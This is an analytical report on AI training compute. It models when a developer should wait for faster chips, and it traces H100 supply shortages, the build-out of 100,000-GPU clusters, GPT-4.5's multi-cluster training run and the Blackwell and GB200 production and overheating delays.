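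One more day of training adds about 1.1% to the compute of a 90-day run. If the largest runs in the field grow 5× a year, the frontier grows by about 0.44% in that same day. By this rough calculation, a developer that cared only about the size of its run relative to the frontier on release day would keep training for about seven and a half months, when the two rates become equal. Real runs have stopped at about three months. Developers could be stopping earlier to avoid losing customers or to use the chips for other work. A wish for better hardware could not explain it, because the developer already has its chips when it decides whether to continue.

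### One better chip on a known date

Nvidia's customers usually know roughly how well the next chip will perform and when it should arrive. Because chips improve in steps, the value of waiting depends on how close the next release is. The model below is this report's own calculation.

Suppose that a run would take *W* days on the chips a developer can buy today. After a delay of *D* days, a new chip arrives with *k* times the price-performance, so the same budget finishes the same run in *W*/*k* days. Starting now finishes on day *W*, and waiting finishes on day *D* + *W*/*k*. Waiting finishes sooner only if

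$$D < W\left(1 - \frac{1}{k}\right)$$

The right-hand side is the computing time that the better chip saves. The wait has to be shorter than that.

For the step from the H100 to the GB200, *k* needs a speed ratio and a cost ratio. SemiAnalysis put the GB200's dense BF16 speed 153% above the H100's, or about 2.5 times as fast. Nvidia's own specifications for the H100 and the GB200 list speeds twice as high, but the ratio between them is the same. On cost, Patel and Nishball (2025), in *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks*, estimated that owning a GB200 GPU costs about 1.6 times as much as owning an H100, counting purchase, power and other running costs. Then

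$$k = \frac{2.5}{1.6} \approx 1.56, \qquad 1 - \frac{1}{k} = 0.36$$

If a training run would take 100 days on H100s, it is worth waiting up to 36 days for GB200s. A six-month wait is worthwhile only if the run would take about 17 months or more on H100s.

The inequality also applies to a fixed deadline, with the number of days until the deadline, *T*, in place of *W*. Today's chips can run for all *T* days, while the new chips can run for *T* − *D* days at *k* times the speed. Waiting gives more compute if *D* is less than *T*(1 − 1/*k*). A developer with nine months until its deadline should wait at most a little over three months.

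Waiting for a chip *k* times as fast finishes a run sooner only if the wait is shorter than 1 − 1/*k* of the run's length on current chips. That fraction is always less than 1, so waiting more than 100 days never speeds up a 100-day run, even if the new chip would finish it instantly. Developers usually hear about a new generation a year or more before it ships, so if they have chips and a run of ordinary length ready at the announcement, they will finish sooner by starting then. With a new generation every two years and *k* at 1.56, waiting speeds up a 90-day run only if the developer is ready in the 32 days before a release, or about 4% of the time.

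A 90-day run is too short to justify any wait if chips improve steadily, but when they improve in steps, waiting a week can be worthwhile even for a three-week run.

Waiting can also lose more time than it gains. A developer that delays a 100-day run for GB200s expected in 30 days would finish on day 94, six days sooner than if it had started immediately. If the chips arrive a month late, it would finish on day 124 and lose 24 days. Waiting could save at most 36 days, if the chips came immediately, but the possible loss grows with each day the chips are late.

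A developer that can start today and only wants a larger run does better to train for longer than to wait for newer chips. Suppose it waits six months and then trains for 100 days on GB200s. For the same money, it could get as much compute from 156 days on H100s. If it started on H100s at once, it would finish about four months earlier.

Training methods also improve during the wait. If the developer has to commit to a method at the start and methods improve 3× a year, the longest worthwhile wait for a 100-day run rises from 36 days to about 44, and a six-month wait becomes worthwhile for runs of about nine and a half months. Better methods would justify some delay even without a new chip, so only part of that wait is due to hardware.

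### How much better the next chip is

The 36-day result depends on *k*, which depends on what limits the developer. Prices alone can change *k* substantially. Patel and Nishball's ratio compares the two systems in August 2025, after H100 server prices had fallen for about 18 months. A developer deciding in 2023 or 2024 had to compare the H100's price at that time with a later price for the GB200. The Nesov system prices used earlier ($45,000 and $55,000 per chip) give a cost ratio of only 1.22 and raise *k* to about 2.05.

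Renting at retail prices lowers *k*. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA H100 SXM* lists an H100 at $1.17 an hour for the largest cloud companies and $1.78 at retail. Its page for the NVIDIA GB200 lists $1.86 and $4.00. The price ratio between the two chips is again about 1.6 for the largest companies, but it is 2.25 at retail, where *k* falls to 1.11. A renter paying retail gets only slightly more computing per dollar from the newer chip, because the higher price offsets most of the performance gain. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* similarly reports that H100s can offer the best price-performance for training in the 2026 rental market.

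If a developer is limited by its site's electricity supply, a chip's power use matters more than its price. That power should include the host processor, the network and a share of the cooling. SemiAnalysis lists this all-in power as 1.37 kW for an H100 and 1.87 kW for a GB200 GPU. A 100 MW site could therefore run about 73,000 H100s or 53,500 GB200 GPUs, and the GB200s would be about 1.83 times as fast in total. Counting only the chips' own power ratings, 700 W and 1,200 W, would put the advantage at 1.46 times. The all-in advantage is larger because each chip needs roughly another 670 W, so a faster chip has less overhead per unit of computing.

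A power limit adds another reason to wait. A developer that uses all the power at its only site for H100s can't install GB200s when they arrive unless it removes working machines. If it had a limited budget but spare power, it could add the new chips alongside the old ones.

Software matters at least as much as any of these, because *k* compares peak speeds and developers only get a fraction of the peak. Multiplying *k* by the ratio of the new chip's utilisation to the old chip's accounts for this. Patel and Nishball trained a model of GPT-3's size on the same 128 H100s with successive versions of Nvidia's software. In BF16, utilisation rose from 34% in January 2024 to 54% in December. H100s had already been shipping in large numbers for about a year when that period began.

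With H100s at 54% utilisation, a GB200 cluster has to reach about 35% to be better value. At 34%, *k* would be 1.56 × 34/54, or 0.98. Utilisation is lower in large real runs than in the benchmark. Meta reported 41% for Llama 3.1 405B on 16,000 H100s, which lowers the GB200's break-even point to about 26%. These figures are illustrative, because early GB200 clusters may have had higher or lower utilisation than H100s, but they show why a developer might wait for utilisation to improve even after a new chip is available.

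Nvidia's marketing gives a high estimate, projecting that GB200 systems would train a very large language model four times as fast as H100s, with about 32,800 chips of each kind. Nearly all of the speedup beyond 2.5 times would have to come from higher utilisation or lower-precision number formats. At 1.6 times the cost, a fourfold speedup would make *k* 2.5.

| Basis for comparing the GB200 with the H100 | *k* | Longest useful wait for a 100-day run | Shortest run that justifies a six-month wait |
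|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's projected training speed, cost of ownership | 2.5 | 60 days | 10 months |
| BF16 peak, Nesov's system prices | 2.05 | 51 days | 12 months |
| BF16 peak, fixed site power | 1.83 | 45 days | 13 months |
| BF16 peak, cost of ownership | 1.56 | 36 days | 17 months |
| BF16 peak, retail rental price | 1.11 | 10 days | 5 years |
| Cost of ownership, 34% utilisation against 54% | 0.98 | none | none |

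Even in the most favourable row, delaying a 100-day run is worthwhile only if the wait is two months or less. A six-month wait would be worthwhile only if the run took at least ten months on H100s, more than three times as long as the largest runs whose lengths are known.

### Chips that outlast the run

These comparisons ignore what today's chips are still worth when the new generation arrives. Suppose the developer starts now, sells its chips on day *D* for a fraction *ρ* of what they cost, buys new ones and continues from its saved state. It finishes on day

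$$D + \frac{W - D}{\rho k}$$

This is sooner than waiting whenever *D* is greater than *W*(1 − *ρ*). If the old chips keep 90% of their price, the longest useful wait for a 100-day run falls from 36 days to 10. If their price falls until a dollar buys the same speed in old chips as in new ones, *ρ* equals 1/*k* and the longest useful wait is 36 days again.

Hardly anyone sells a cluster in the middle of a run, and moving a run to different chips takes engineering work. A developer can get much the same benefit as selling by keeping the old cluster for experiments or customers, or by renting it out. The market for old chips was strong in 2026. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reported an analysis by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz in which H100 rents had risen 35% since January. Rents for every chip model in the analysis were 9% to 143% higher than they would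 have been if chips lost value evenly over six years. The cloud company CoreWeave has signed contracts running into 2029 for A100s, a chip from 2020, according to Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit*.

Those rents reflect a shortage, and a developer in 2023 couldn't have counted on them. A developer that expected H100s to lose most of their value when Blackwell arrived had more reason to wait to buy. In hindsight, buying early was safer than the usual depreciation schedule suggested.

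### Buying a cluster and starting a run

A developer can sensibly wait much longer to buy a cluster than to start a run, because a cluster serves many runs, as well as experiments and customers. If the developer will use the cluster until a fixed date four years from now, *T* in the deadline version of the inequality is 48 months, and the longest worthwhile wait is 0.36 × 48, or about 17 months. If GB200s arrive within that time, waiting for them gives the developer more total compute by the end of the four years than buying H100s today.

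That total counts compute in the fourth year as equal to compute this month. AI companies value this month's compute much more, because rivals keep releasing models and a frontier run soon becomes ordinary. If a unit of compute loses half its value with each year of delay, the longest worthwhile wait falls from 17 months to about seven, which is still far longer than the 36 days for a 100-day run. A six-month wait can therefore be reasonable for a large purchase even though it makes no sense for a single run, at least if the developer has other chips to use in the meantime.

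Once a developer owns a cluster, the cost of a run is the value of whatever else the chips could have done in that time. At 40% utilisation, 100,000 H100s need about 146 days to complete a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in FP8, or 293 days in BF16. Renting the chips out for 146 days at SemiAnalysis' retail price would bring in about $625 million. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* gives this as one reason companies have held back from runs of that size, which would tie up their chips for months while cheaper ways to improve models were available. When rents go up, a run on chips the developer already owns also costs more.

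A developer can also have good reason to delay a run for a cluster that it has already ordered. It has committed the money, so the cost of the chips drops out and *k* no longer measures what it gains by waiting. The relevant number is how many times faster the whole new cluster is than the one it has now. Call this *m*. Waiting finishes sooner if

$$D < W\left(1 - \frac{1}{m}\right)$$

where *W* is the time the run would take on the existing cluster. Take a developer that has 25,000 H100s and will receive 100,000 more in a separate cluster. For a run that takes 100 days on the new cluster, *m* is 4 and *W* is 400 days, so waiting up to 300 days still finishes sooner. Both clusters use the same chip. All of the gain comes from size, and none from a better hardware generation.

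The developer could start on the small cluster and move the run when the large one is ready. If the large cluster arrives after 300 days, the small one will have done three quarters of the work, and the run will finish on day 325 instead of day 400 on the small cluster alone. But the small cluster would be unavailable for experiments for those ten months, and the developer would have to commit to a model design and training method without learning from those experiments first. A developer with the money for a larger model and an interest in training one may therefore still sensibly wait, and use its existing chips for smaller models.

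This delay is mostly a wait for supply, because the developer would start on the larger cluster today if it were ready. To attribute the delay to a hardware generation, one would have to show that the developer turned down a similarly fast cluster of older chips that was available earlier.

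## 2022 to 2024: from 25,000 A100s to 100,000 H100s

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, a few weeks before the first H100 systems shipped. Two years later, companies were running clusters of 100,000 H100s. In 2023, the main obstacle to a much larger run was that Nvidia's suppliers could not package H100s fast enough. By mid-2024, the main obstacle was finding a site with enough power for them.

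### H100 supply

Nvidia announced the H100 in March 2022 and planned to have it on the market by the third quarter, but narrowly missed that date. Smith (2022), in *NVIDIA*, reported in September that the chip was in full production and that server makers would ship the first systems in October. Buyers of Nvidia's own H100 server had to wait until early 2023. In March 2023, Nvidia announced that Meta had an H100 system running internally and that Microsoft was offering H100 machines in a private preview on Azure, its cloud service. OpenAI relied on Microsoft for its computers and may have had access earlier, but probably not on a large scale.

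By then, OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 had set off a rush for AI chips. In May 2023, NVIDIA (2023) said it was "significantly increasing our supply to meet surging demand". Its executives told investors on a call that they expected substantially more supply in the second half of the year than in the first, according to excerpts collected by CapEdge. They also said an inexperienced buyer could take months to get a data centre working after the equipment arrived.

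Nvidia's sales give a rough idea of how scarce the chips were. TrendForce's *No Demand Lull?* (2024) reported data-centre revenue of $22.6 billion for February to April 2024, up 427% in a year, which puts the same quarter of 2023 at about $4.3 billion. The servers for a cluster of 100,000 H100s cost more than $4 billion. In early 2023, then, one such cluster would have taken roughly everything Nvidia sold to data centres in three months, and those sales included A100s and networking equipment. A year later, a quarter's sales would have covered five. (Nvidia doesn't make every part of a server, so the true numbers are somewhat higher.)

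The bottleneck in 2023 was CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), a packaging step that mounts a processor beside its memory on a thin layer of silicon that connects them. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes Nvidia's processors and did most of this packaging. In the *Q2 2023 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (20 July 2023), TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, said the company had no trouble making enough processors for its AI customers but found it very hard to package everything they wanted. TSMC planned to double its CoWoS capacity between 2023 and 2024, and Wei expected the shortage to ease towards the end of 2024.

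The rest of TSMC's business was in a slump. The company expected its 2023 revenue to fall by about 10%, and its factories were running below capacity, which helps explain why processors were plentiful. AI server chips brought in only about 6% of revenue, and the chairman, Mark Liu, warned that nobody could extrapolate the "short-term frenzy" over AI to the long term. TSMC therefore had some reason to be cautious about building capacity for a single kind of customer, although Wei said it was adding packaging lines as quickly as it could.

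Liu was less optimistic than Wei about when the shortage would end. In September 2023 he said that TSMC was meeting about 80% of its customers' packaging needs and that relief would take a year and a half, which would have been about March 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC*. SiliconANGLE (2023) reported from the same interview that demand for CoWoS had tripled in a year. Meanwhile, Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors that the company had approved other suppliers for the packaging step and expected its supply to rise every quarter through 2024, according to MarketBeat's *NVIDIA Q2 2024 Earnings Call Transcript*. Even so, in May 2024 Nvidia expected its Hopper chips to stay in short supply for some time and saw no lull in demand before Blackwell.

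The shortage was probably worse than the 80% figure suggests, because TSMC's customers were chip designers such as Nvidia, which had probably already cut their orders to what they thought TSMC could deliver. Nvidia then decided which of its own buyers to supply first, so a large customer like Microsoft could get chips while a start-up waited. The shortage is strong evidence that a 100,000-chip cluster was out of reach in early 2023, but it doesn't show how many H100s OpenAI could have had by the end of that year.

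### Cluster sizes before and after summer 2024

The best-documented H100 clusters of this period had about as many chips as GPT-4's cluster of A100s. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,000 H100s, and in March 2024 it described two clusters of 24,576 H100s each. Each has a peak of 2.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s in BF16, roughly three times that of GPT-4's cluster, almost entirely because the chip is faster. At 40% utilisation, one of these clusters would produce about four times GPT-4's training compute in 100 days, which is slightly more than most leading models used up to September 2025.

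The jump to 100,000 chips came in the summer of 2024. In mid-June, Patel and Nishball wrote that OpenAI with Microsoft, xAI and Meta were racing to build clusters of that size. At the start of September, Elon Musk announced that xAI had brought its 100,000 H100s in Memphis online. On 4 September, Patel, Nishball and Eliahou Ontiveros (2024) wrote in *Multi-Datacenter Training* that the leading clusters had reached 100,000 GPUs that year.

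Microsoft's cluster is harder to date. Patel and colleagues described its largest training cluster, an air-cooled site in Arizona, as already in use in September 2024, with more buildings planned there. OpenAI had to split GPT-4.5's training across several clusters, so it probably couldn't use 100,000 H100s at the Arizona site as one system much before September 2024.

### What the growth in cluster speed consisted of

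If GPT-4's cluster had 24,000 A100s, its peak speed was about 7.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s in BF16. A cluster of 100,000 H100s peaks at 9.9 × 10¹⁹, about 13 times as much:

$$\frac{9.9\times10^{19}}{7.5\times10^{18}} \approx \underbrace{\frac{100{,}000}{24{,}000}}_{\text{more chips: } 4.2} \times \underbrace{\frac{9.9\times10^{14}}{3.14\times10^{14}}}_{\text{faster chips: } 3.2} \approx 13$$

The larger number of chips contributed slightly more to the increase than the new chip generation did. If GPT-4's cluster had 20,000 chips, the lowest estimate, the number of chips grew 5-fold and the total increase was about 16-fold. If it had 25,000, the highest estimate, the number of chips grew 4-fold and the total increase was just under 13-fold. The gain from the new generation is the same in both cases.

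Matching a cluster of 100,000 H100s would have taken about 315,000 A100s. At 400 W each, those A100s alone would have drawn 126 MW, compared with 70 MW for the H100s. GPT-4's 24,000 A100s had drawn only about 10 MW, so chip power still rose about sevenfold, even though the H100 was more efficient.

The next table shows what 100 days of training yields. The H100 rows use the highest utilisation that Patel and Nishball reported for models of around a trillion parameters, so they are closer to upper limits than to averages.

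| Cluster | Format | Utilisation | FLOP in 100 days | Relative to the A100 cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24,000 A100s | BF16 | 33% | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 1 |
| 24,576 H100s | BF16 | 40% | 8.4 × 10²⁵ | 4 |
| 100,000 H100s | BF16 | 40% | 3.4 × 10²⁶ | 16 |
| 100,000 H100s | FP8 | 35% | 6.0 × 10²⁶ | 28 |

The third row is 16 times the first, rather than 13, because the H100s also run at higher utilisation. Part of the 28-fold increase in the last row comes from counting lower-precision operations.

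Epoch AI estimates that xAI used 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train Grok 3 over 90 days. On 100,000 H100s, that would take 60% utilisation in BF16, far above the reported rates, or 30% in FP8. xAI therefore probably trained in FP8, or used more than 100,000 chips for part of the run.

### Power, buildings and networks

Patel and Nishball estimate that the computing equipment in a 100,000-H100 cluster needs about 150 MW. Each H100 accounts for 700 W. The rest of its server, such as the network cards and power supplies, adds about 575 W per GPU, and storage and network switches outside the servers add around 10% to the total. El Capitan, which they describe as the largest national-laboratory supercomputer, needs about 30 MW.

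They estimate that a cluster of this size uses 1.59 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, costing $124 million. That is an average of about 180 MW, so the figure presumably includes cooling and other losses outside the computing equipment. The electricity bill is about 3% of the cost of the servers, so developers could easily afford the power but had difficulty finding a site that could supply it.

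In mid-2024, no single data-centre building had room for a new 150 MW cluster, so a "100,000-GPU cluster" usually meant several buildings on one campus. Patel and Nishball were tracking more than 15 projects by Microsoft, Meta, Google, Amazon and others that would have enough space for a cluster of that size.

Chips are harder to connect when they are spread across several buildings. Copper cables are cheap and reliable but reach less than three metres. The cheaper kind of optical link reaches about 50 metres. Links long enough to join buildings, from 500 metres to about two kilometres, can cost 2.5 times as much, and those with a longer range cost at least ten times as much.

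Switches route data between the chips, and large clusters need several layers of them. One or two layers can connect every chip in a small cluster to every other at full speed. Doing the same for 100,000 chips would take four layers, and the optical links between the layers would be too expensive. Builders instead divide the cluster into islands, with full speed inside each island and slower connections between them. In one design that Patel and Nishball describe, three layers of switches connect the 24,576 H100s within each of four islands, and a fourth layer joins the islands at one seventh of the speed. Meta had already used the same seven-to-one ratio between eight islands in clusters of up to 32,000 GPUs.

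Developers divide the training work to suit this network. A model the size of GPT-4 (1.8 trillion parameters by SemiAnalysis's estimate) needs about 10.8 terabytes of memory for its parameters and the working data used to update them, enough to fill at least 135 H100s. The GPUs inside one server split each layer of the model between them, which requires constant communication over the fastest links. Different servers in an island hold different layers. Each island trains its own copies of the model on different data, and the islands combine their updates after each step. Combining updates moves the least data, so it can use the slowest connections.

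### Failures every half hour

Standard training is synchronous, meaning that all the chips finish a step before any of them starts the next. A single broken link can therefore stop the whole run. Patel and Nishball assume that each GPU's network link lasts five years on average before it fails. With 100,000 links, the expected time to the first failure is

$$\frac{5\ \text{years}}{100{,}000} = \frac{2{,}628{,}000\ \text{minutes}}{100{,}000} \approx 26\ \text{minutes}$$

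At that rate, a 100-day run would have about 5,500 link failures. With equally reliable links, GPT-4's 24,000 chips would have had a link failure every 110 minutes. The five-year lifetime is an assumption, though, and the calculation excludes memory errors, stuck drivers and overheating network cards. Some customers, including Microsoft and OpenAI, used a networking module that halves the number of links on the server side. Even if each of those links lasts only four years, the expected time to the first failure rises to 42 minutes.

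Developers usually recover from a failure by reloading a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model's state. If they save one every 100 steps and each step takes two seconds, a failure just before the next save loses 99 steps of work on 100,000 chips, or 229 GPU-days. Patel and Nishball conclude that a cluster this large would spend more time restarting than training if it recovered from every optical failure this way.

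The lost steps alone can't account for that, because they take at most 198 seconds, or 13% of the 26 minutes between failures. The conclusion holds only if each restart takes more than about ten minutes, which is plausible when 100,000 chips have to reload a model and resume training in sync.

A faster method keeps spare servers running and copies the model's state to them from chips that are still working. An H100 has 80 GB of memory and a 400-gigabit-per-second link, so the copy takes about 1.6 seconds. The run loses at most one step, and each failure uses about four GPU-days in total. According to Patel and Nishball, most leading AI companies had adopted this method by mid-2024. Smaller firms mostly still used checkpoints because that was simpler.

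Chips that slow down without failing also delay training, because one chip running 10% slow makes the whole run 10% slow. At ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, utilisation fell from 40% to 30% during one run as more chips slowed down, until engineers removed them and restarted from a checkpoint. Hardware can also corrupt results without raising an error.

Failures are most frequent when equipment is new. Patel and colleagues describe a long quiet period after these early failures, then more failures near the end of the equipment's life. Careful operators therefore run a new cluster hard for a while before training on it. This delays the start of a large run after the chips arrive, and it means that the first run on a new hardware generation is likely to have lower utilisation than usual.

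### GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5, known internally as Orion, on 27 February 2025. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) describes it as the company's largest model for chat. In April 2025, OpenAI published a recorded conversation between its chief executive, Sam Altman, and three people who had worked on the model. Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5* is a machine-made summary of that conversation. Its wording is unreliable (it gets one speaker's name wrong), but its dates fit the other evidence.

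According to the summary, the project began about two years before the recording, around spring 2023, when OpenAI knew that a large new cluster was coming. The team prepared for about a year before starting the main run. It carried out trial runs, tested which new features still helped as models grew, and, from six to nine months before the start, designed the model and the computing system together. That puts the start of the main run at about spring 2024. This date fits with Patel and Nishball's statement in June 2024 that OpenAI had only recently begun training its next tier of model. It also fits with the model's knowledge cutoff of October 2023, reported in *OpenAI’s GPT-4.5 Goes Big*, a news article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

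If the run began in mid-May 2024 and lasted the 90 to 165 days that Epoch AI estimated, it ended between mid-August and late October, which leaves four to six months for post-training, testing and release.

The *Wall Street Journal* gave a less orderly account in December 2024, based on unnamed sources. It reported that a test run in mid-2023 had gone slowly, which suggested that a full-sized run would be very long and very expensive. It also reported that Microsoft had expected the new model around mid-2024.

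To have a model ready by mid-2024, OpenAI would have had to start a run of about 100 days by early 2024. The run seems to have started in spring, so most of the delay came before training began. The cluster could have been late, or the design could have performed badly in the 2023 test and needed more work. The public evidence doesn't show which explanation is right, and both may be. The year of preparation suggests that the team lacked more than chips in 2023.

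OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across several clusters rather than wait for a single site large enough for the whole run. Amin Tootoonchian, its chief system architect, said in the recording that no one cluster had the compute the team needed and that OpenAI had to change its software to use several. The goal was about ten times GPT-4. At the release, OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, told Big Technology that GPT-4.5 was at the "next order of magnitude", and Epoch AI's estimate of 6 to 27 times is consistent with that. To reach ten times GPT-4's compute in 100 days, in BF16 at 40% utilisation, OpenAI needed about 63,000 H100s, or two and a half clusters of the size Meta had described in March 2024.

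Splitting the run let OpenAI start a few months before the leading 100,000-chip clusters were ready, so it doesn't seem to have been waiting for better hardware. Google had already trained Gemini 1.0 Ultra across several data centres, but the method was new to OpenAI and added to the engineering work.

The team launched the run with problems still unresolved, and the equipment failed often in the early months before becoming more reliable. Progress was so slow at first that the estimated time to completion was at one point around two years, but fixes made during the run brought the estimate down. Occasional crashes that had looked like several unrelated bugs came from a single fault in a rarely used part of the summation function in PyTorch, a standard machine learning library. The project took hundreds of people and, at times, almost all of OpenAI's effort.

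Chips were still scarce when OpenAI finished GPT-4.5. Altman said at the release that the company was "out of GPUs", and it initially offered the model only to developers and to subscribers on its most expensive personal plan.

### Could OpenAI have trained for longer on A100s?

OpenAI already had a working cluster when GPT-4 finished training, so it could have kept using those chips if better ones were slow to arrive.

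Running the same cluster for longer would not have worked for a tenfold increase in training compute. GPT-4 took about 95 days, so a run ten times as large would have taken 950 days. Starting at the end of August 2022, it would have finished in April 2025, after OpenAI had released GPT-4.5. A cluster of 100,000 H100s could do the same training in about 63 days, so a run started on one as late as the start of February 2025 would still have finished first. The A100 run would also have used 2022 model design and training methods, and it would have left OpenAI without its largest cluster while ChatGPT was attracting millions of users.

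For a smaller increase over GPT-4, training on A100s would have been faster than waiting for H100s. The 8.6-month limit from the steady-improvement model allows a run of 5.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 2.8 times as large as GPT-4. Started at the end of August 2022, it would have finished in May 2023. To finish by then on 24,576 H100s, OpenAI would have needed the new chips working by early March, before Microsoft had opened even its private preview.

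Google took a step of about this size with Gemini 1.0 Ultra, which it trained on its TPUs and announced in December 2023. OpenAI didn't, and chip supply is a poor explanation because the company already had the cluster. It had other uses for those A100s, and a gain of less than threefold may not have seemed worth most of a year.

OpenAI could also have bought more A100s. With 100,000 of them, a tenfold run would have taken about 230 days, so a cluster finished in mid-2023 could have completed it in early 2024, about a year before GPT-4.5 came out. But OpenAI would have had to order the chips around autumn 2022, before it knew from ChatGPT how many people would use such a model, and when a chip three times as fast was about to ship. A developer that turned down A100s then would have been choosing to wait, but no public evidence shows whether OpenAI considered buying more.

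By spring 2023 that option was mostly gone. The A100 also used CoWoS packaging, so ordering it didn't avoid the shortage, and it delivered less than a third of the computation of an H100. While packaging was the bottleneck, every A100 built in place of an H100 reduced the total computation available, so a developer that wanted the largest possible run had good reason to wait for H100s.

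## 2024 to 2025: the delays to Blackwell and the GB200 rack

Nvidia announced Blackwell in March 2024, while developers were still building the first clusters of 100,000 H100s. A Blackwell GPU had about two and a half times the H100's peak speed, so it was the natural choice for the next clusters. But a flaw in the chip delayed production in 2024. By early 2025 customers were receiving racks of Blackwell chips, and several had trouble getting them to work.

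### The flaw in the chip

According to Quartz, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told investors that Blackwell would start shipping in the company's second fiscal quarter, which ended on 28 July 2024. Five days later, The Information reported that design flaws would delay the chips by three months or more, with no big shipments until the first quarter of 2025.

The report relied on unnamed sources, two of whom Fortune (2024) describes as people who help produce the chip and its server hardware. A Microsoft employee and one other person said that Nvidia had told Microsoft that week about a delay to its most advanced Blackwell models. A few days later, Wu and King (2024), in *Nvidia chip delays risk eroding its AI edge*, also reported engineering problems with two new chips, citing people familiar with the situation. Their article makes the first report somewhat more credible, although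 the same people may have spoken to both newsrooms.

Nvidia did not deny a delay. Reuters' *Delay to Nvidia's new AI chip could affect Microsoft, Google, Meta* (2024) quoted the company as saying that demand for Hopper, the generation that includes the H100, was very strong and that customers were already receiving Blackwell samples. Nvidia also told The Information that production was "on track to ramp" later in the year. These statements could all be true even if the schedule had slipped by months.

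On 28 August, Nvidia disclosed in a filing with the US securities regulator (*Form 8-K*, 2024) that it had changed the Blackwell mask to improve the yield, which is the share of chips that work. The mask is the set of templates used to print circuits on silicon. Nvidia's gross margin had fallen from 78.4% to 75.1% in a quarter, partly because the company had written down low-yielding Blackwell material. It now planned to start increasing production in its fourth quarter, from late October 2024 to late January 2025, and expected several billion dollars of Blackwell revenue that quarter.

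The size of the delay depends on whether shipping means sending samples or production chips. Nvidia sent samples in the second quarter, and Fortune described the fourth quarter as the late end of a range that Nvidia had already announced. But frontier models are trained on production chips, and if Huang meant those, shipping started about two quarters late.

In October, Huang said that the chip had worked but a design flaw had kept the yield low, and that it was "100% Nvidia's fault" (Gronholt-Pedersen and Mukherjee, 2024, *Nvidia's design flaw with Blackwell AI chips now fixed, CEO says*, Reuters). He dismissed reports of tension with TSMC as "fake news" and credited TSMC with helping to fix the problem. His admission confirmed what unnamed sources had said in August about the flaw.

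The most detailed technical account is *Nvidia's Blackwell Reworked* (Patel, Chu and Nishball, 2024), which SemiAnalysis published two days after The Information's report. It traces the problem to packaging, the step that had also limited the H100. The H100's processor and memory sit on a single slab of silicon, but a slab big enough for Blackwell's two large processor dies and their memory would be brittle and expensive. TSMC's newer method, CoWoS-L, replaces the slab with an organic material that has small silicon bridges embedded wherever the chips need to connect. But silicon and the organic material expand at different rates when heated, so the package can warp, and the bridges between the two dies must be placed very precisely.

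Patel and colleagues reported rumours that Nvidia had to redesign the bridges and the top wiring layers of the chip, and they called this a primary cause of the delay. The wiring rumour fits the mask change that Nvidia disclosed later that month. TSMC also had too little CoWoS-L capacity. It was building a new plant and converting older packaging lines, but Nvidia had been aiming for more than a million chips a quarter. SemiAnalysis therefore expected the problems to reduce the number of chips shipped more than they delayed the first shipment, and expected extra Hopper shipments to make up part of the shortfall. In its filing, Nvidia also forecast that Hopper shipments would rise in the second half of its fiscal year.

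### Seventy-two chips in one rack

Nvidia concentrated its limited Blackwell supply on the GB200 systems, which were also the hardest to install. A GB200 NVL72 rack contains 18 compute trays with four GPUs each. NVLink, Nvidia's fastest connection, joins all 72 GPUs through a backplane of copper cables at the back of the rack. Each GPU can send 900 gigabytes per second over these links, about nine times as much as over the network between racks. In its August 2024 *Earnings Call Transcript*, Nvidia said the 72 GPUs can "act as a single GPU".

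Copper can carry signals this fast only a few metres, so the GPUs have to sit close together, which concentrates the heat. At 1,200 W each, the GPUs alone draw 86 kW. SemiAnalysis puts the whole rack, including processors, switches and other parts, at about 125 kW, and TechSpot gives a range of 120 to 132 kW. Most data centres are built for 12 to 20 kW a rack, and H100 installations typically used about 20 kW.

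Fans can't remove that much heat from a single rack, so the GB200 uses liquid cooling, with coolant flowing through the trays. The building needs pipes, pumps and much more power for each rack position, so a company could not install GB200 racks in a working H100 site without upgrading it. SemiAnalysis expected most smaller cloud companies to avoid the rack for this reason and buy air-cooled systems instead.

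In August 2024, Patel and colleagues listed early problems with power delivery, overheating, leaking water connectors and complex circuit boards. They considered most of them minor and blamed packaging for the shortfall in volume, which was probably right for 2024. Such problems mattered more once the chips became available, because a customer can't use a delivered rack until it stays cool and its links work.

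### Overheating reports and cut orders

In November 2024, The Information reported that Blackwell GPUs were overheating in the 72-chip servers and that Nvidia had revised the rack's design several times, as TrendForce's *NVIDIA GB200 Racks Reportedly Overheat, Major Clients Cut Orders* (2025) later recounted. Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang denied that the racks had overheated in initial testing.

On 13 January 2025, The Information reported that Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business, Google and Meta had cut some of their orders for GB200 racks (Bajwa, 2025, *Nvidia's biggest customers delaying orders of latest AI racks, The Information reports*, Reuters). Each had ordered at least $10 billion of the racks. According to the report, the first racks were overheating and had glitches in the connections between chips. Some customers planned to wait for a later version of the rack, and others planned to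 buy older chips.

Reuters relayed The Information's reporting and did not claim to have confirmed it. The Information cited three people at suppliers and two customers who had dealt with the technical faults, all unnamed. It also noted that such defects are common in new types of chip.

Nvidia and Amazon declined to comment to Reuters, and the other three companies did not immediately respond. TeckNexus' *Nvidia Faces AI Rack Delays Amid Overheating Issues* cites a source at Google who said that its data-centre orders were going ahead as planned, but that source is also anonymous and the statement covers only one of the four customers. Taiwanese server manufacturers called the reports rumours and said that production was on schedule, according to Wccftech's *Taiwanese Server Manufacturers Deny Overheating Issues with NVIDIA’s GB200 AI Servers*, which took the denial from a Taiwanese newspaper.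 The manufacturers had a commercial interest in denying a problem, though they would also have known about one early.

The order cuts appear to have done little harm to Blackwell sales, which reached $11.0 billion in the quarter that ended on 26 January 2025, well above the several billion that Nvidia had forecast. Customers may have cut only a small part of their orders, or other buyers may have taken the racks. But revenue is weak evidence that racks are working, because Nvidia can book a sale long before a data centre has the equipment running.

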